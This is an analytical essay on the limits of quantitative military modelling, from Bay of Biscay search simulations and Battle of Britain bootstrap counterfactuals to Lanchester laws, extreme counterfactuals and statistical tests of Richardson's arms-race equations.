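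Each change had a measurable effect, but a forecast based on the current sweep rate held for only a few months because each German reaction changed the rate. With 5,000 hours of flying and ten U-boats in the Bay, a sweep rate of 300 gives about 115 sightings. After the Germans installed their first receivers, the same effort would have produced about 23.

Waters questions whether aircraft should have been hunting U-boats on passage at all. He says that aircraft escorting convoys sank far more U-boats per hour flown and per aircraft lost, and that wartime analysts never examined the question. His averages don't settle it, because an extra aircraft sent to an already well-protected convoy might have achieved less than the average. The sweep rate could not settle it either, because it measures only how well a search is going.

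John Slessor took over Coastal Command in February 1943. Weapons and Warfare notes that in 1946 he gave the scientists much of the credit for winning the battle in the Bay, but later disparaged "slide-rule strategy" in his autobiography.

### Simulating the search

Sixty years later, *Bay of Biscay* (Champagne, 2003) described a computer simulation in which individual aircraft and U-boats follow simple rules. Champagne ran it 20 times for each of two six-month periods and compared the average totals with the real ones.

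| Period | Real sightings | Simulated | Real sinkings | Simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 1942 – March 1943 | 135 | 154 | 3 | 3.2 |
| April – September 1943 | 319 | 334 | 32 | 32.1 |

These totals are very close. Champagne had adjusted the number of aircraft until the flying hours matched the record, but that is very different from fitting the sightings themselves. He also had to guess how long U-boats spent in port.

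The monthly figures look much worse. Champagne and Hill (2005), in *Simulation Validation with Historic Outcomes*, list the sightings in every run. For the second period, they work out as follows:

| 1943 | April | May | June | July | August | September |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real sightings | 52 | 98 | 60 | 81 | 7 | 21 |
| Simulated average | 44 | 49 | 52 | 61 | 64 | 64 |
| Range over 20 runs | 35–60 | 29–60 | 44–67 | 43–79 | 45–75 | 48–79 |

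In four of the six months, the real figure falls outside the range of all 20 runs. R-squared for the monthly averages is about −0.3, so a flat line at the real average would have fitted better. The simulated total matches the real one because too few sightings up to July offset far too many afterwards.

The collapse in August fits Morse and Kimball's account, in which the Germans sharply reduced the number of U-boats they sent out and told the rest to stay submerged as much as possible. The simulation includes neither change. Its U-boats also always dive when they see an aircraft, and they never shoot one down. The real U-boats spent part of that summer fighting back on the surface, as Baxter describes, and at one point Coastal Command was losing an aircraft a day in the Bay.

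Champagne and Hill had only one real campaign to compare with their simulation, so they used a bootstrap to create alternative histories, each made by drawing six months at random, with replacement, from the six real ones. They paired 20 of these histories with the 20 simulation runs, tested whether one set tended to have higher totals, and repeated the whole procedure 20 times. The test never rejected the simulation for the second period. But it compares totals, so it can't detect monthly errors that cancel out. It is also lenient, because the real months vary so much that a simulation could be wrong by 50 sightings over the six months and still pass about half the time.

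They concluded that the model was "sufficiently valid", but left the final decision to its users. That judgment seems reasonable for estimating total sightings while neither side changes its methods. The model would be a poor guide to what another 20 aircraft would have achieved, since the Germans would probably have reacted to them. *Using Agent-based Simulation and Game Theory* (Hill, Champagne and Price, 2004) combined the simulation with game theory, which is a more promising way to study moves and countermoves.

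### Why analysts could test these predictions

Convoys sailed and aircraft attacked repeatedly, so wartime analysts had many similar events to count. They also had clear measures of success, such as the share of ships lost. The changes to practice were modest, and results came within months, soon enough to reverse a mistake. A proposal to slow AI development, by contrast, might be tried only once.

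Morse and Kimball thought their methods worked best at first where operations were "numerous, simple, and roughly similar", and they expected slow progress on large battles, which are few and complicated. They also thought changes should be small, because commanders rarely depart far from tactics that work, so the records contain little information about very different ones. They advised treating two very different tactics as equal unless the calculated results differed by a factor of about three or more.

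Even small changes could provoke a reaction. In another area, analysts found that patrol aircraft were spending nearly all their time close to shore, where there were few submarines. When some aircraft moved further out, the submarines there soon became more wary and sightings per hour fell. The outer area still yielded three times as many sightings per hour as the inshore one, so the move was worthwhile, but the original figures had overstated the benefit.

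These examples probably also make the analysts look more reliable than they were. Morse and Kimball drew mainly on their own group's work, and they say that secrecy would keep many instructive cases from ever being published. Their book includes disappointments, such as anti-torpedo nets that weren't worth their cost, but these are mostly equipment failures that analysts discovered, not failures of the analysts' own predictions. Without a list of every recommendation that commanders tried, nobody can work out how often the predictions came true.

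### Morse and Kimball on Lanchester's equations

Morse and Kimball were much more cautious about Lanchester's equations than about the analyses of convoys or depth charges. They thought the measured rates of loss were usually too inaccurate to use in equations of any complexity. They presented the equations as directions for further research, "rather than as descriptions of methods of proven utility", and told readers they could skip the more detailed mathematics.

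In their own data on fighter combat in the Pacific, American pilots shot down about ten Japanese fighters for each one they lost. This ratio hardly depended on how many aircraft took part, which fits the linear law better than the square law.

They also calculated how much luck matters in a small battle. If five fighters meet three equally good ones, the square law predicts that the five will win with four survivors. When chance decides who is hit next, the three win 11% of the time under the square law and 23% of the time under the linear law.

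Morse and Kimball thought it was important to find out how closely the laws apply to each type of warfare. Lawrence quotes this on the Dupuy Institute's website and argues that the later tests have answered the question for land warfare. Blackett's advice rested on counts of ships lost, not on a general law of combat, so convoy commanders could act on it without waiting for that answer.

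## Alternative battles computed from historical records

Wartime analysts could test their advice on convoys because commanders could try larger ones on later voyages. The Battle of Britain happened only once, so nobody can test a different German plan. YHWAG, a group of mathematicians and historians at the two universities in York, England, instead computes alternative versions of a battle from the records of the real one. The group explains its methods to general readers in *Quantifying Counterfactual Military History* (2023).

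### The argument over counterfactual history

On BBC radio in 2012, the military historian Michael Howard said that "grown-up historians don't waste time on counterfactuals". MacKay, Price and Wood, in *Weighing the Fog of War*, disagree but accept that such questions are treacherous. One supposition leads to another, after a few steps the records no longer constrain the story, and a charlatan can easily invent a misleading alternative. For example, if Germany had begun its air campaign against Britain in early June 1940, it would have needed aircraft that were still fighting in France. France might then have held out longer, and Germany might have lacked the French airfields it needed to attack Britain.

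Still, historians who explain events can't avoid counterfactuals. Anyone who calls Germany's switch from bombing airfields to bombing London a blunder is claiming that Germany would have done better to keep bombing airfields. MacKay and colleagues add that historians who treat outcomes as inevitable will judge people unfairly, because a commander who took a sensible risk and was unlucky will look foolish.

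This is a good answer to Howard, but it doesn't make any particular counterfactual reliable. Niall Ferguson, a historian who defends counterfactuals, has asked how anyone can tell probable alternatives from improbable ones. In *Killing Captain Hindsight*, MacKay (2022) favours what the historian Allan Megill calls "restrained" counterfactual history. In the York group's version, the analyst changes one or two decisions and builds everything else from recorded events.

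### Numbers in the Battle of Britain

In the summer and autumn of 1940, the German air force (the Luftwaffe) tried to win control of the air over southern England by destroying Fighter Command, the part of the Royal Air Force (RAF) that defended Britain. Both sides thought Germany needed control of the air before it could invade. The Germans mostly attacked shipping and the coast in July, then turned increasingly to airfields. From 7 September they mainly bombed London. In October they switched mostly to night bombing, and by then Fighter Command was growing stronger.

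Johnson and MacKay (2011), in *Lanchester models and the battle of Britain*, fitted the general Lanchester formula, including its exponents, to daily losses and sorties (a sortie is one flight by one aircraft). British losses were roughly proportional to the number of German sorties to the power 1.2, and German losses to the number of German sorties to the power 0.9. MacKay gives an R-squared of 0.66 for the logarithm of British losses and 0.49 for the logarithm of German losses. Once German sorties were included, adding British sorties improved neither fit much.

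On these figures, doubling the German sorties went with 2.3 times the British losses but only 1.9 times the German losses, so the Luftwaffe did relatively better on days when it flew more sorties. In the earlier formula for fighting strength, the exponent on numbers (α) was about 1.3 for the Germans and 0.8 for the British, so greater numbers helped the attacker more than the defender.

MacKay applies this to an old argument about tactics. Trafford Leigh-Mallory, a senior RAF commander, wanted to gather five or more squadrons into a "Big Wing" before attacking. Keith Park, who commanded the squadrons in the south-east, used his fighters sparingly. A side gains from concentrating its forces only if the power is above 1, so MacKay sides with Park.

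The Battle of Britain alone supports this only weakly. If the errors in the separate estimates are independent, MacKay's margins of error work out to about ±0.35 for the British power and ±0.25 for the German, so both powers could easily be 1. But chance is a less likely explanation because he found the same pattern in the Pacific (1.3 for the Americans and 0.9 for the Japanese) and in Korea (1.2 for the Americans and 0.1 for the North Koreans).

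A more serious problem is that the RAF mostly took off in response to German raids, so both sides usually flew many sorties on the same days. The data contain few cases where very different numbers of British fighters met similar raids. The fit therefore gives only a rough estimate of what would have happened if Park had sent up twice as many fighters.

### Drawing a new campaign from the real days

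In *Bootstrapping the Battle of Britain*, Fagan, Horwood and colleagues (2020) used the bootstrap, a method that needs no law of attrition. Tom Lucas, who had tested Lanchester's laws on the Ardennes and Kursk, suggested it to them. Champagne and Hill had already used it to resample the months of the Bay of Biscay campaign. Fagan and colleagues resampled days, and they also changed the probability of drawing each day.

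They explain the idea with an imaginary campaign of 100 days, in which Blue uses poor tactics for 70 days and better ones for the last 30. An ordinary bootstrap draws 100 days from these, allowing repeats, and each day has a 1% chance of being picked in each draw.

To find out what would have happened if Blue had changed tactics after about 40 days, the analyst changes these chances. Each of the first 70 days now has a 0.57% chance and each of the last 30 a 2% chance, so an average campaign contains 40 days of the old tactics and 60 of the new. The analyst creates thousands of campaigns this way, a method called a weighted bootstrap, and counts how many Blue wins.

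Fagan and colleagues had records of the real battle for 114 days, from 10 July to 31 October, listing the number of pilots lost and the Germans' main target each day. They divided the days into phases, including one from 24 August to 6 September, when the attacks gradually concentrated on airfields, and another from 7 September, when London was the main target.

They also needed a rule for who wins. Britain was building enough fighters, so they based the rule on pilots:

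pilot strength = 1,259 + 0.85 × 11 × days − pilots lost

Fighter Command had 1,259 pilots on 6 July and received about 11 new ones a day. A new pilot counts as 0.85 of an experienced one because novices died or dropped out faster. One squadron lost 33% of its novices within a month, compared with 22% of its experienced pilots.

In the simulation, Germany invades if pilot strength stays below a threshold from 15 to 5 days before a possible landing date. The tides allowed landings only within three days of a quarter-moon, which meant around 8 September, 24 September or 8 October. The simulation stops at the decision to invade and doesn't cover the landing, in which the Royal Navy would have been a deadly threat to the German barges.

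Nobody knows what threshold would have persuaded Hitler to invade, so Fagan and colleagues worked backwards from what a historian might believe. They first ran 100,000 campaigns without changing the German plan. A historian who thinks the real battle was a coin toss needs a threshold that Britain stays above half the time, which is 1,437.5 pilots. One who gives Britain an 84% chance needs a threshold of 1,383, and one who gives it 97.7% needs 1,328.5. These thresholds are one standard deviation apart, about 54.5 pilots. (The standard deviation measures how widely the results spread around their average.)

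They kept these thresholds and ran 10,000 campaigns for each of five alternative German plans. The table gives Britain's chance of avoiding an invasion attempt.

| Changed German plan | Historian who began at 50% | Historian who began at 84% | Historian who began at 97.7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No switch to London | 9.1% | 31.2% | 63.7% |
| More attacks on airfields, none on London | 1.1% | 9.0% | 33.6% |
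| Campaign begins three weeks earlier | 0.3% | 3.8% | 18.0% |
| Earlier start and no switch to London | 0.1% | 1.0% | 8.3% |
| Earlier start, more attacks on airfields, none on London | Almost 0 | 0.01% | 0.4% |

### Why the shift matters more than the level

The starting percentages in the table are the historians' own opinions. The thresholds don't independently support them, since all three are higher than the 1,259 pilots Fighter Command had in early July. Taken literally, the threshold for a historian who starts at 50% implies that Germany would have invaded even after Fighter Command had grown by 14%.

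The effect of changing the plan depends much less on those opinions. For all three historians, the percentage for the campaign without London fits a bell curve whose average is about 86 pilots lower than before, or roughly 1.6 standard deviations. They can therefore disagree about how close the real battle was and still agree on how much the switch to London mattered. But the historian who began at 97.7% still thinks Britain would probably have held out, while the one who began at 50% now thinks it probably wouldn't have.

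At the assumed rate, Britain's training schools replaced the 86 pilots in about nine days.

The effect of the earlier start is almost twice as large, but this plan changes more than the starting date. The two phases of heaviest attacks took 30 days in the real battle, including a five-day lull, and Fagan and colleagues stretched them over the 51 days from 18 July to 6 September. The early start also gives the Germans another possible landing date in late August. Fighter Command begins with 165 fewer pilots, but three weeks of new arrivals would have more than made up for that by early July. The result therefore comes mostly from the longer fighting and the earlier landing date.

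Fagan and colleagues doubt that Germany could have started so early. Much of the Luftwaffe was busy in France for most of June, and the historian Stephen Bungay puts its losses in that campaign at 1,428 aircraft, about half its operational strength. Better attacks on airfields would have required much better intelligence about which airfields mattered. Fagan and colleagues therefore conclude that an invasion had little chance of success without major changes to history, even though these plans greatly improve Germany's chances in the simulation. The bootstrap estimates what would have followed from a different decision, but historians still have to judge whether anyone could have made that decision.

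### Problems the method doesn't reveal

Fagan and colleagues include one counterfactual only as a warning. When they changed the proportion of clear days to match the usual weather for the season, Britain's chances rose from 50% to 58% in one case and from 97.7% to 98.5% in another. Nothing in the output indicated a problem, but they think almost all of this apparent effect of the weather is false, because the weather differed from one phase of the battle to another. If clear days were more common during the heaviest attacks, for example, drawing fewer clear days would also mean drawing fewer heavy attacks.

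The reverse can happen when the analyst changes the phases. Without the switch to London, the simulated attacks on airfields continue until 6 October, but the days used to simulate them all come from late August or early September. The simulation therefore gives the Germans summer weather and daylight in October.

The timing of losses in the real battle raises another doubt. Johnson and MacKay found that losses on both sides, as a share of sorties, fell sharply after 15 September, more than a week after the switch to London. Fagan and colleagues acknowledge this drop but argue that it favoured neither side. But their rule counts only British pilots, so lower losses on both sides still raise Britain's chances. When they replace the London phase with more days of airfield attacks, they also remove the period of lower losses, whatever caused it. An analyst who simulated the rest of September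 by sampling days before the 15th would probably have predicted too many losses.

The airfield phase also lasted only 14 days, and the simulation uses them to fill 44 days. If Britain was unlucky in those two weeks, all 10,000 simulated campaigns reflect that bad luck. Suppose daily pilot losses typically differed from their average by 7. The 14-day average would then be uncertain by about 2 pilots a day, or about 56 over an extra month. This uncertainty is large compared with the estimated effect of 86 pilots, and running more simulations wouldn't reduce it.

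Drawing days independently also assumes that one day's fighting doesn't affect the next. Fagan and colleagues say this would be absurd for Napoleon's Waterloo campaign, where each day changed the situation for the following one. The assumption is more reasonable for an air campaign from fixed bases, but tired pilots and damaged airfields could still link one day to the next. If successive days' losses had a correlation of 0.3, the outcomes would be about 36% more spread out, and the effect of not bombing London would shrink from 1.6 standard deviations to about 1.2.

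Neither side adapts in the simulation. Fighter Command could have reacted to heavier losses by transferring more pilots from other types of aircraft, avoiding more fights or pulling its squadrons back north of the Thames. The Germans might have run short too, but the rule for invasion ignores their losses, so the simulated Luftwaffe can keep up its heaviest attacks for as long as the analyst chooses. These omissions favour Germany, which is a good reason to treat 9.1% and 63.7% as lower limits on Britain's chances.

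The method also can't include anything unprecedented, so no simulated day can be worse for Britain than the worst real one. The Luftwaffe might have done much better by systematically destroying Britain's radar stations, but the German staff officer Paul Deichmann opposed this because he wanted radar to bring the RAF's fighters up to battle. The records contain no day on which Fighter Command fought without its radar network, so no choice of weights can show what would have happened without it.

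Fagan and colleagues describe the bootstrap as free of mathematical models. They assume no attrition law, so this is true of combat, but they treat the days as interchangeable, which is a strong assumption about how a campaign works. They say clearly that the method is justified only as far as that assumption holds.

### Dogger Bank and approximate Bayesian computation

The York group had no series of days to draw from when modelling a single naval battle. On 24 January 1915, British and German battlecruisers, fast ships with heavy guns and thin armour, met near the Dogger Bank in the North Sea. The British sank the older German ship *Blücher* and badly damaged the *Seydlitz*. Just after 11 a.m., a muddled signal from the British flagship, the *Lion*, made the other British ships stop chasing the main German force. Many people in the navy, and later historians, believed Britain would have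 won a decisive victory without the signal.

MacKay, Price and Wood tested this belief in the longer academic version of *Weighing the Fog of War*. They simulated the battle shot by shot, using a version of the square law with chance built in. Each shell has some probability of hitting, and a hit may put one gun turret out of action or, with a small chance, destroy or disable the whole ship.

The difficulty is that nobody knows the right probabilities. Approximate Bayesian computation finds plausible ones by trial and error:

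1. The analyst chooses a range of likely values for each unknown, called a prior. Here the priors came from the average of Dogger Bank and the much larger battle of Jutland in 1916.
2. The computer draws a set of values from these ranges and simulates the battle.
3. It compares the result with the record and keeps the values if the two are close enough.
4. It repeats this many times, searching near the values it has kept and gradually demanding a closer match.

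MacKay and colleagues compared six numbers: the hits received, turrets lost and ships lost on each side. Just before the *Lion* and the *Blücher* dropped out, the British had received 22 hits and the Germans 7. Each side had lost two turrets and no ships.

The simulations reproduced the number of hits well, but the British usually lost far more turrets than in reality. In the median run, they had also lost a ship by this point. MacKay and colleagues think the British might have lost as many as three ships in a longer fight. They conclude that the British were very lucky, and that the muddled signal almost certainly saved them from losses.

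When a simulation rarely reproduces the real result, either the model is wrong, its numbers are wrong, or something improbable happened. MacKay and colleagues choose the last explanation, arguing that the square law suits this battle unusually well because two lines of ships fired aimed shots at each other for hours in good visibility. They also say the method can work only in special cases like this, where the situation is simple and the parameters are known fairly precisely.

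The model is reasonable, but the numbers depend heavily on Jutland, where a hit had about a 12% chance of putting a turret out of action. At that rate, 22 hits would knock out between two and three British turrets, close to the two the British actually lost. The much higher losses in the simulation must come mainly from ships that blow up and lose all their turrets at once. Three British battlecruisers blew up at Jutland after fires spread to the explosives that propelled their shells.

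The conclusion therefore depends on the assumption that British ships were as likely to explode in 1915 as at Jutland. After Dogger Bank, the captain of the *Lion* wrote that his ships had fired too slowly and that "rapidity of fire is essential", though he also warned crews not to open powder cases too early. If crews then became more careless to fire faster, the losses at Jutland would overstate the danger in 1915. MacKay and colleagues call the evidence equivocal but think British practice was probably much the same in both battles. Three explosions are also too few to give a precise rate. The expected number in a battle like Jutland could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.6 to 9.

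A median of one lost ship also means that the British could have had up to an even chance of losing none, so this figure alone doesn't show that they were very lucky. But other evidence agrees with the simulation. A fire nearly caused an explosion on the *Lion*, and a lieutenant on another British ship, the *Tiger*, wrote that they had been "marvellously lucky to escape". Together, this evidence casts serious doubt on the story of a wasted victory, though it doesn't establish how many ships the British would have lost in a longer battle.

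### Jutland

Jutland was too complicated for the same simulation, because the fleets kept changing formation and torpedo attacks played a larger part. *Weight of Shell Must Tell* (MacKay, Price and Wood, 2016) uses the square law to explain the British commanders' choices. Under the law, numbers count for more than quality, so it made sense for Britain to build more ships with more and bigger guns and to save money on armour. It also made sense for the British commander, John Jellicoe, to turn away when the Germans wanted a confused fight at close range. Jamie Wood told the University of York's news service that Britain lost more ships and men at Jutland but kept its superiority in numbers.

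Jellicoe wrote to Lanchester in June 1916 that the square law had become famous in his fleet, so the law can help to explain his decisions. His belief in the law doesn't make it accurate, however. In its gunnery exercises, the Royal Navy counted two ships firing at one target as twice as effective as a single ship, but four ships as only three times as effective. MacKay considers this more than good enough for the square law, but it still suggests that the law exaggerates the benefit of concentrating many ships on one target.

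### How far a question is from the data

*The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals* (King and Zeng, 2006) explains why some of these questions are much riskier than others. In its example, a model of US presidential approval fitted to past data might give a sensible estimate of how much approval would fall if inflation rose by 2 percentage points. The same model will also give an estimate for a rise of 200 points without any error in the calculation, but nobody should believe that estimate.

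The reason is underdetermination, meaning that several models can fit the same data. A straight line and a gentle curve may be indistinguishable within the recorded range but diverge quickly beyond it. The usual margin of error omits this uncertainty because it assumes that the chosen model is right. Looking for a better model won't help either, because there are no data far beyond the recorded range to test the models against.

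King and Zeng prove a general limit on the disagreement. Suppose two models give about the same prediction at some point in the data, and that their slopes are never steeper than L₁ and L₂. Then

difference between their predictions ≤ (L₁ + L₂) × distance from the data.

For example, if neither model changes its estimate by more than 3 casualties for every 100 extra soldiers, the two can differ by at most 60 casualties when the question is 1,000 soldiers away from the data, and by at most 600 when it is 10,000 away. These are maximums, so the models may still agree on distant questions, but the data can no longer rule out a large disagreement.

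With one variable, it is easy to see whether a question lies outside the data. With two, the check is like stretching an elastic band around all the recorded points on a graph and seeing whether the new point falls inside. The enclosed area is called the convex hull, and King and Zeng found a fast way to do the same check with many variables. A point can fall outside the hull even if each of its values is common. There have been many autocracies and many countries as rich as Canada, but King and Zeng found that an autocratic Canada in 1996 fell outside the hull of their data, while an autocratic Poland in 1990 fell inside.

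They applied the check to research on the effects of democracy, using 5,814 records, each covering one country in one year. They switched every full democracy to an autocracy and vice versa. Only 28.4% of the resulting cases fell inside the hull. Among autocracies switched to full democracies, fewer than 18% did. Their companion paper, *When Can History Be Our Guide?*, also covers United Nations peacebuilding and concludes that history doesn't contain enough information to answer some questions.

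Sambanis and Michaelides criticised this approach in 2008 and proposed other measures. King and Zeng replied in *Empirical versus Theoretical Claims about Extreme Counterfactuals* (2009) that those measures depend on assumptions that observational data can't test. They conceded that their own check may be too cautious if the assumptions are true. A researcher with strong independent reasons to trust a particular equation can therefore extrapolate further from the data than the check would suggest. The daily casualty records give no such reason to trust any one attrition law for a land battle.

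The doubled landing at Iwo Jima is an extreme counterfactual, because the record contains no day with close to 146,000 Americans in action.

The bootstrap still extrapolates, even though every day in a simulated Battle of Britain really happened. The simulated campaign contains 44 consecutive days of the airfield phase, while the longest run in the record is 14, so its result depends on assuming that days are interchangeable. A simulation of one more week of attacks on airfields would depend on that assumption much less than a simulation of another month.

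## Statistical tests of arms-race and technology-race models

Most combat models hold the opponent's behaviour fixed, so their results go wrong when a real opponent reacts. Arms-race models describe how much each side builds in response to the other, so a government could in principle use them to predict whether its rival would slow down if it did. That prediction is only as good as the evidence that rivals respond to each other in a regular way. In a race to develop a new technology, it also depends on how much the winner gains by arriving first.

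### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and Quaker, began writing equations for the causes of war while he was serving with an ambulance unit in the First World War. He published them in 1919. In the form given by Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, they are

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

Here x and y are the two countries' levels of arms. The first country arms faster the more arms its rival has (k, the reaction term) and more slowly the more it already has itself (a, the cost term). It also adds arms at a constant rate g because of grievances unrelated to the rival's arms. The corresponding numbers for the second country are l, b and h.

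If the first country acquires one extra unit of arms, the level at which the second country settles rises by l/b, which in turn raises the first country's level by k/a times that amount. Each round trip therefore multiplies the increase by kl/ab. If ab is greater than kl, the increases shrink and both countries settle at a steady level. If kl is greater, the increases grow and the race escalates.

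In the simplest example, the two sides are identical, with a cost term of 1 and a grievance of 10. Each side's steady level is then 10/(1 − k). The table shows what happens if both start with no arms and the rates are per year.

| Reaction term | Arms after 5 years | Arms after 50 years | Steady level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 39 | 99 | 100 |
| 0.95 | 44 | 184 | 200 |
| 1.00 | 50 | 500 | None |
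| 1.05 | 57 | 2,236 | None |

Raising the reaction term from 0.90 to 0.95 doubles the steady level, and raising it to 1.00 removes the steady level. But after five years, neighboring cases among these three differ by only about 12%, which is well within the usual errors in military spending figures. An analyst with a few years of data could easily mistake a race that will never level off for one that is about to stabilize.

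Smith also points out that Richardson never said exactly what the terms mean. The cost term could measure how much military spending exhausts a country, how quickly a country moves towards the level of arms it wants, or how slowly its bureaucracy works. The equation is the same in all three cases, so it is hard to say whether an estimate of 0.3, for example, is reasonable.

Richardson described the equations as "what people would do if they did not stop to think". This seriously limits their use in studying arms control, because a treaty is an attempt to make people stop and think. If a treaty works, the reaction terms estimated before it will no longer apply.

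### Growth that only looks like a race

Richardson tested his model on the combined military spending of the two European alliances from 1908 to 1914. Spending grew exponentially, as the model predicts for an unstable race, and he took this as support. But Smith notes that the same curve could result from each country's own arms industry and budget process, or from a shared reaction to some third country.

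Suppose two countries each have 100 units of arms and both increase them by 5% a year. Richardson's equations fit this perfectly with a reaction coefficient of 1.05, a cost coefficient of 1 and no grievance term. A budget model, in which each defence ministry gets 5% more every year whatever the rival does, fits equally well. If the second country then cuts its arms to 50, Richardson's equations predict that the first country's arms will start falling at a rate of 47.5 a year (1.05 × 50 − 100), while the budget model predicts that they will keep rising by 5 a year.

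This is the same underdetermination as in the casualty records, and it affects the main question about races, which is whether restraint by one side would lead to restraint by the other. To separate the two models, researchers need to see how one country responded in years when the other changed course for its own reasons, but such years are rare. The best predictor of a country's military spending is usually what it spent the year before, which leaves little variation for the rival's spending to explain.

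Researchers must also choose whether to measure dollars, shares of national income or weapons, which exchange rate to use, and how many years to allow for a reaction. Smith warns that a researcher can keep trying combinations until one confirms what they already believed.

### The United States and the Soviet Union

Most statistical tests did not find an arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union, even though the Cold War looks like the obvious example of one. *A micro approach to mathematical arms race analysis* (Aboughoushe, 1992) reviews this research and reports that most of it attributed both countries' arms purchases overwhelmingly to domestic causes. Dunne, Perlo-Freeman and Smith (2009), in *Determining Military Expenditures*, regard the evidence as ambiguous and dependent on how researchers set up the equations.

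Aboughoushe argued that earlier studies were wrong to test whether a superpower reacts to its rival's whole budget, because it reacts to particular weapons. He therefore counted nuclear warheads by type. He found that each side reacted to the other's submarine-launched warheads between 1972 and 1987. He also found a strong but unequal interaction in warheads on land-based missiles between 1960 and 1971. He found no interaction in the total number of warheads from 1967 to 1984.

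A reaction could plausibly disappear in aggregate data. But each of these tests uses fewer than twenty annual figures, and Aboughoushe chose a different period for each type of weapon, based on when it mattered most to military planners. Other periods might give different results.

McGinnis and Williams (1989), in *Change and Stability in Superpower Rivalry*, used data on military spending, diplomatic hostility and the American economy, and found instead that both superpowers behaved roughly like rational planners who anticipate each other's decisions. If they are right, the usual tests could miss a real race. A government that expects its rival to build more missiles next year will start building now, so its spending won't lag behind the rival's in the way Richardson's model implies.

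The figures for Soviet spending are also estimates. In 1976 the CIA roughly doubled its estimate of the share of national output that the Soviet Union spent on defence, mostly because it had underestimated what the weapons cost, not because it had found more of them. American leaders could only react to what they believed at the time, so a researcher who uses the corrected figures tests for a reaction to numbers those leaders didn't have.

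### India and Pakistan

Richardson's model has done best on India and Pakistan. *The Econometrics of Military Arms Races* (Dunne and Smith 2007) uses the two countries as its main example of his equations. According to Smith, there was reasonable evidence that each country's spending responded to the other's in a stable way from 1962 to 1997. After 1997 the relationship seems to have broken down, at about the time both countries became nuclear powers.

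An analyst in 1997 with a model that fitted 36 years of data would have been wrong about the following years because of a structural break. Nuclear weapons changed what each country needed from its other forces, and the analyst could not have estimated the size of that change from the earlier data.

Even the earlier success is open to dispute. When the political scientist Ido Oren (1994) accounted for the hostility between India and Pakistan, the apparent arms race disappeared. Missile data also suggest that the two countries have different aims. The Carnegie Endowment (2012) concluded that Pakistan was building missiles to deter a conventional attack by India, while India was mainly trying to strengthen its deterrent against China. Richardson's two equations don't include China, so what looks like India reacting to Pakistan may partly be India reacting to something else that was changing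 at the same time.

### Greece and Turkey

Greece and Turkey are both NATO members but have been hostile to each other for decades. In *Military Expenditure, Economic Performance, and Political Economy of Conflict Resolution*, the economist Jurgen Brauer reviewed six papers on whether the two countries were in an arms race. Some found an arms race, others found none, and the rest found weak evidence at best.

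Part of the disagreement came from the data. Two of the better papers used spending figures from the same Swedish institute, SIPRI, but one used 1985 dollars and the other 1990 dollars. A change of base year should only rescale the figures, but Greek spending was about equal to Turkish spending in the early 1970s in one series and well above it in the other. The date when their spending began to diverge also moved from 1986 to 1989 or 1990. Brauer could find no explanation except the change of base year, and wondered how far anyone could trust the statistical results.

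Smith, Sola and Spagnolo (2000), in *The Prisoners' Dilemma and Regime-Switching in the Greek-Turkish Arms Race*, used a method that doesn't need Richardson's equations. They assumed that each country chose every year to spend either a high or a low share of its national output on its armed forces. This gives four combinations, such as high spending by Greece and low spending by Turkey. Using data from 1958 to 1997, they estimated the probability of moving from each combination to each of the others. In a race, Greece should be more likely to switch to high spending when Turkey's spending is high.

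The data were consistent with each country deciding independently, but not with either simply copying what the other had done the year before. Both countries also tended to stay at the same level for long periods, which Smith and colleagues thought fit political and bureaucratic inertia better than a race.

These results reject only the extreme case in which a country copies its rival's choice every year, so they don't rule out a milder reaction. Such a reaction would be hard to detect, because spending rarely switched between high and low in the forty years of data. Brauer also objects to measuring military spending as a share of output. In 1980 Turkey's military spending fell, but it rose as a share of output because a recession shrank the economy even more. Greece had no reason to feel threatened by that. Smith and colleagues reply that a race should affect a government's priorities, and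 that shares measure those priorities.

Dunne, Nikolaidou and Smith (2005), in *Is there an arms race between Greece and Turkey?*, found that the two countries' military spending was connected over the long run, but not in the way Richardson's model describes. They add that attempts to estimate his model have generally failed.

Dunne and Smith conclude more broadly that the strength of a reaction is unlikely to stay constant over time, in theory or in practice. They think comparisons across many countries may still give a useful average, such as how much military spending in one country tends to cost its neighbours. Such an average could help estimate the total cost of arms races, but it is much less useful for predicting how a particular rival would respond next year. They also warn that researchers concentrate on races in which both sides build the same things because those are easier to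 measure, although races in quality between very different opponents may matter more.

### Do arms races lead to war?

Other researchers asked whether disputes are more likely to turn into wars when the countries involved have been in an arms race. In 1979 Michael Wallace reported that 23 of the 28 serious disputes that followed an arms race led to war, compared with 3 of the other 71.

Diehl (1983), in *Arms Races and Escalation*, tried to reproduce Wallace's finding for disputes between major powers from 1816 to 1970 and could not. One problem was that Wallace had divided the two world wars into pairs of countries and counted each pair as a separate case. If three allies fight three others, one war can become nine cases, and if all six countries had been arming, all nine count as support for the theory. Wallace's index of arms races could also give a high score when only one side was arming.

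*Arms Races and Dispute Escalation* (Sample 1997) then tested several measures of arms races on several lists of disputes. The last row of the table shows one of these tests, which used Diehl's measure.

| Study | Disputes with an arms race that led to war | Other disputes that led to war |
|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| Diehl | 3 of 13 (23%) | 9 of 73 (12%) |
| Sample | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) |

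Diehl's difference could easily be due to chance, because only three wars in his data followed arms races. Sample's study, the most convincing of the three, used more disputes and found a clear link with every measure and list she tried. Removing the disputed cases from the world wars made little difference. Wallace was probably right that the link exists but badly wrong about its size, because about three quarters of the disputes in Sample's arms-race group did not lead to war.

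We can't tell from any of this how many wars would have been avoided if the countries had not armed. Governments that expect a war have good reason to prepare for it, so arms races would often come before wars even if they never caused one. More detailed data don't remove this problem. Choulis, Mehrl and Ifantis (2022), in *Arms Racing, Military Build-Ups and Dispute Intensity*, used monthly records from 1985 to 2020 and found that Turkish military build-ups were associated with more Turkish flights into airspace claimed by Greece. But the Turkish government controls both, and a worsening quarrel could lead it to increase both.

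### Races for patents and better products

Economists also use race models for companies. If only the first company to patent an invention earns anything from it, each has a reason to spend more when its rivals do, and together they may spend far too much. The pharmaceutical industry seems a likely place to find this behaviour, because drug patents are very valuable.

In *Racing To Invest?*, Cockburn and Henderson (1994) used internal data on individual research programmes at ten major drug companies. They needed this much detail because two companies with similar research budgets may be working on different diseases. They found little evidence of racing. A company's investment was only weakly related to its rivals' investment in the same field, and its own research tended to produce better results when its rivals' research succeeded.

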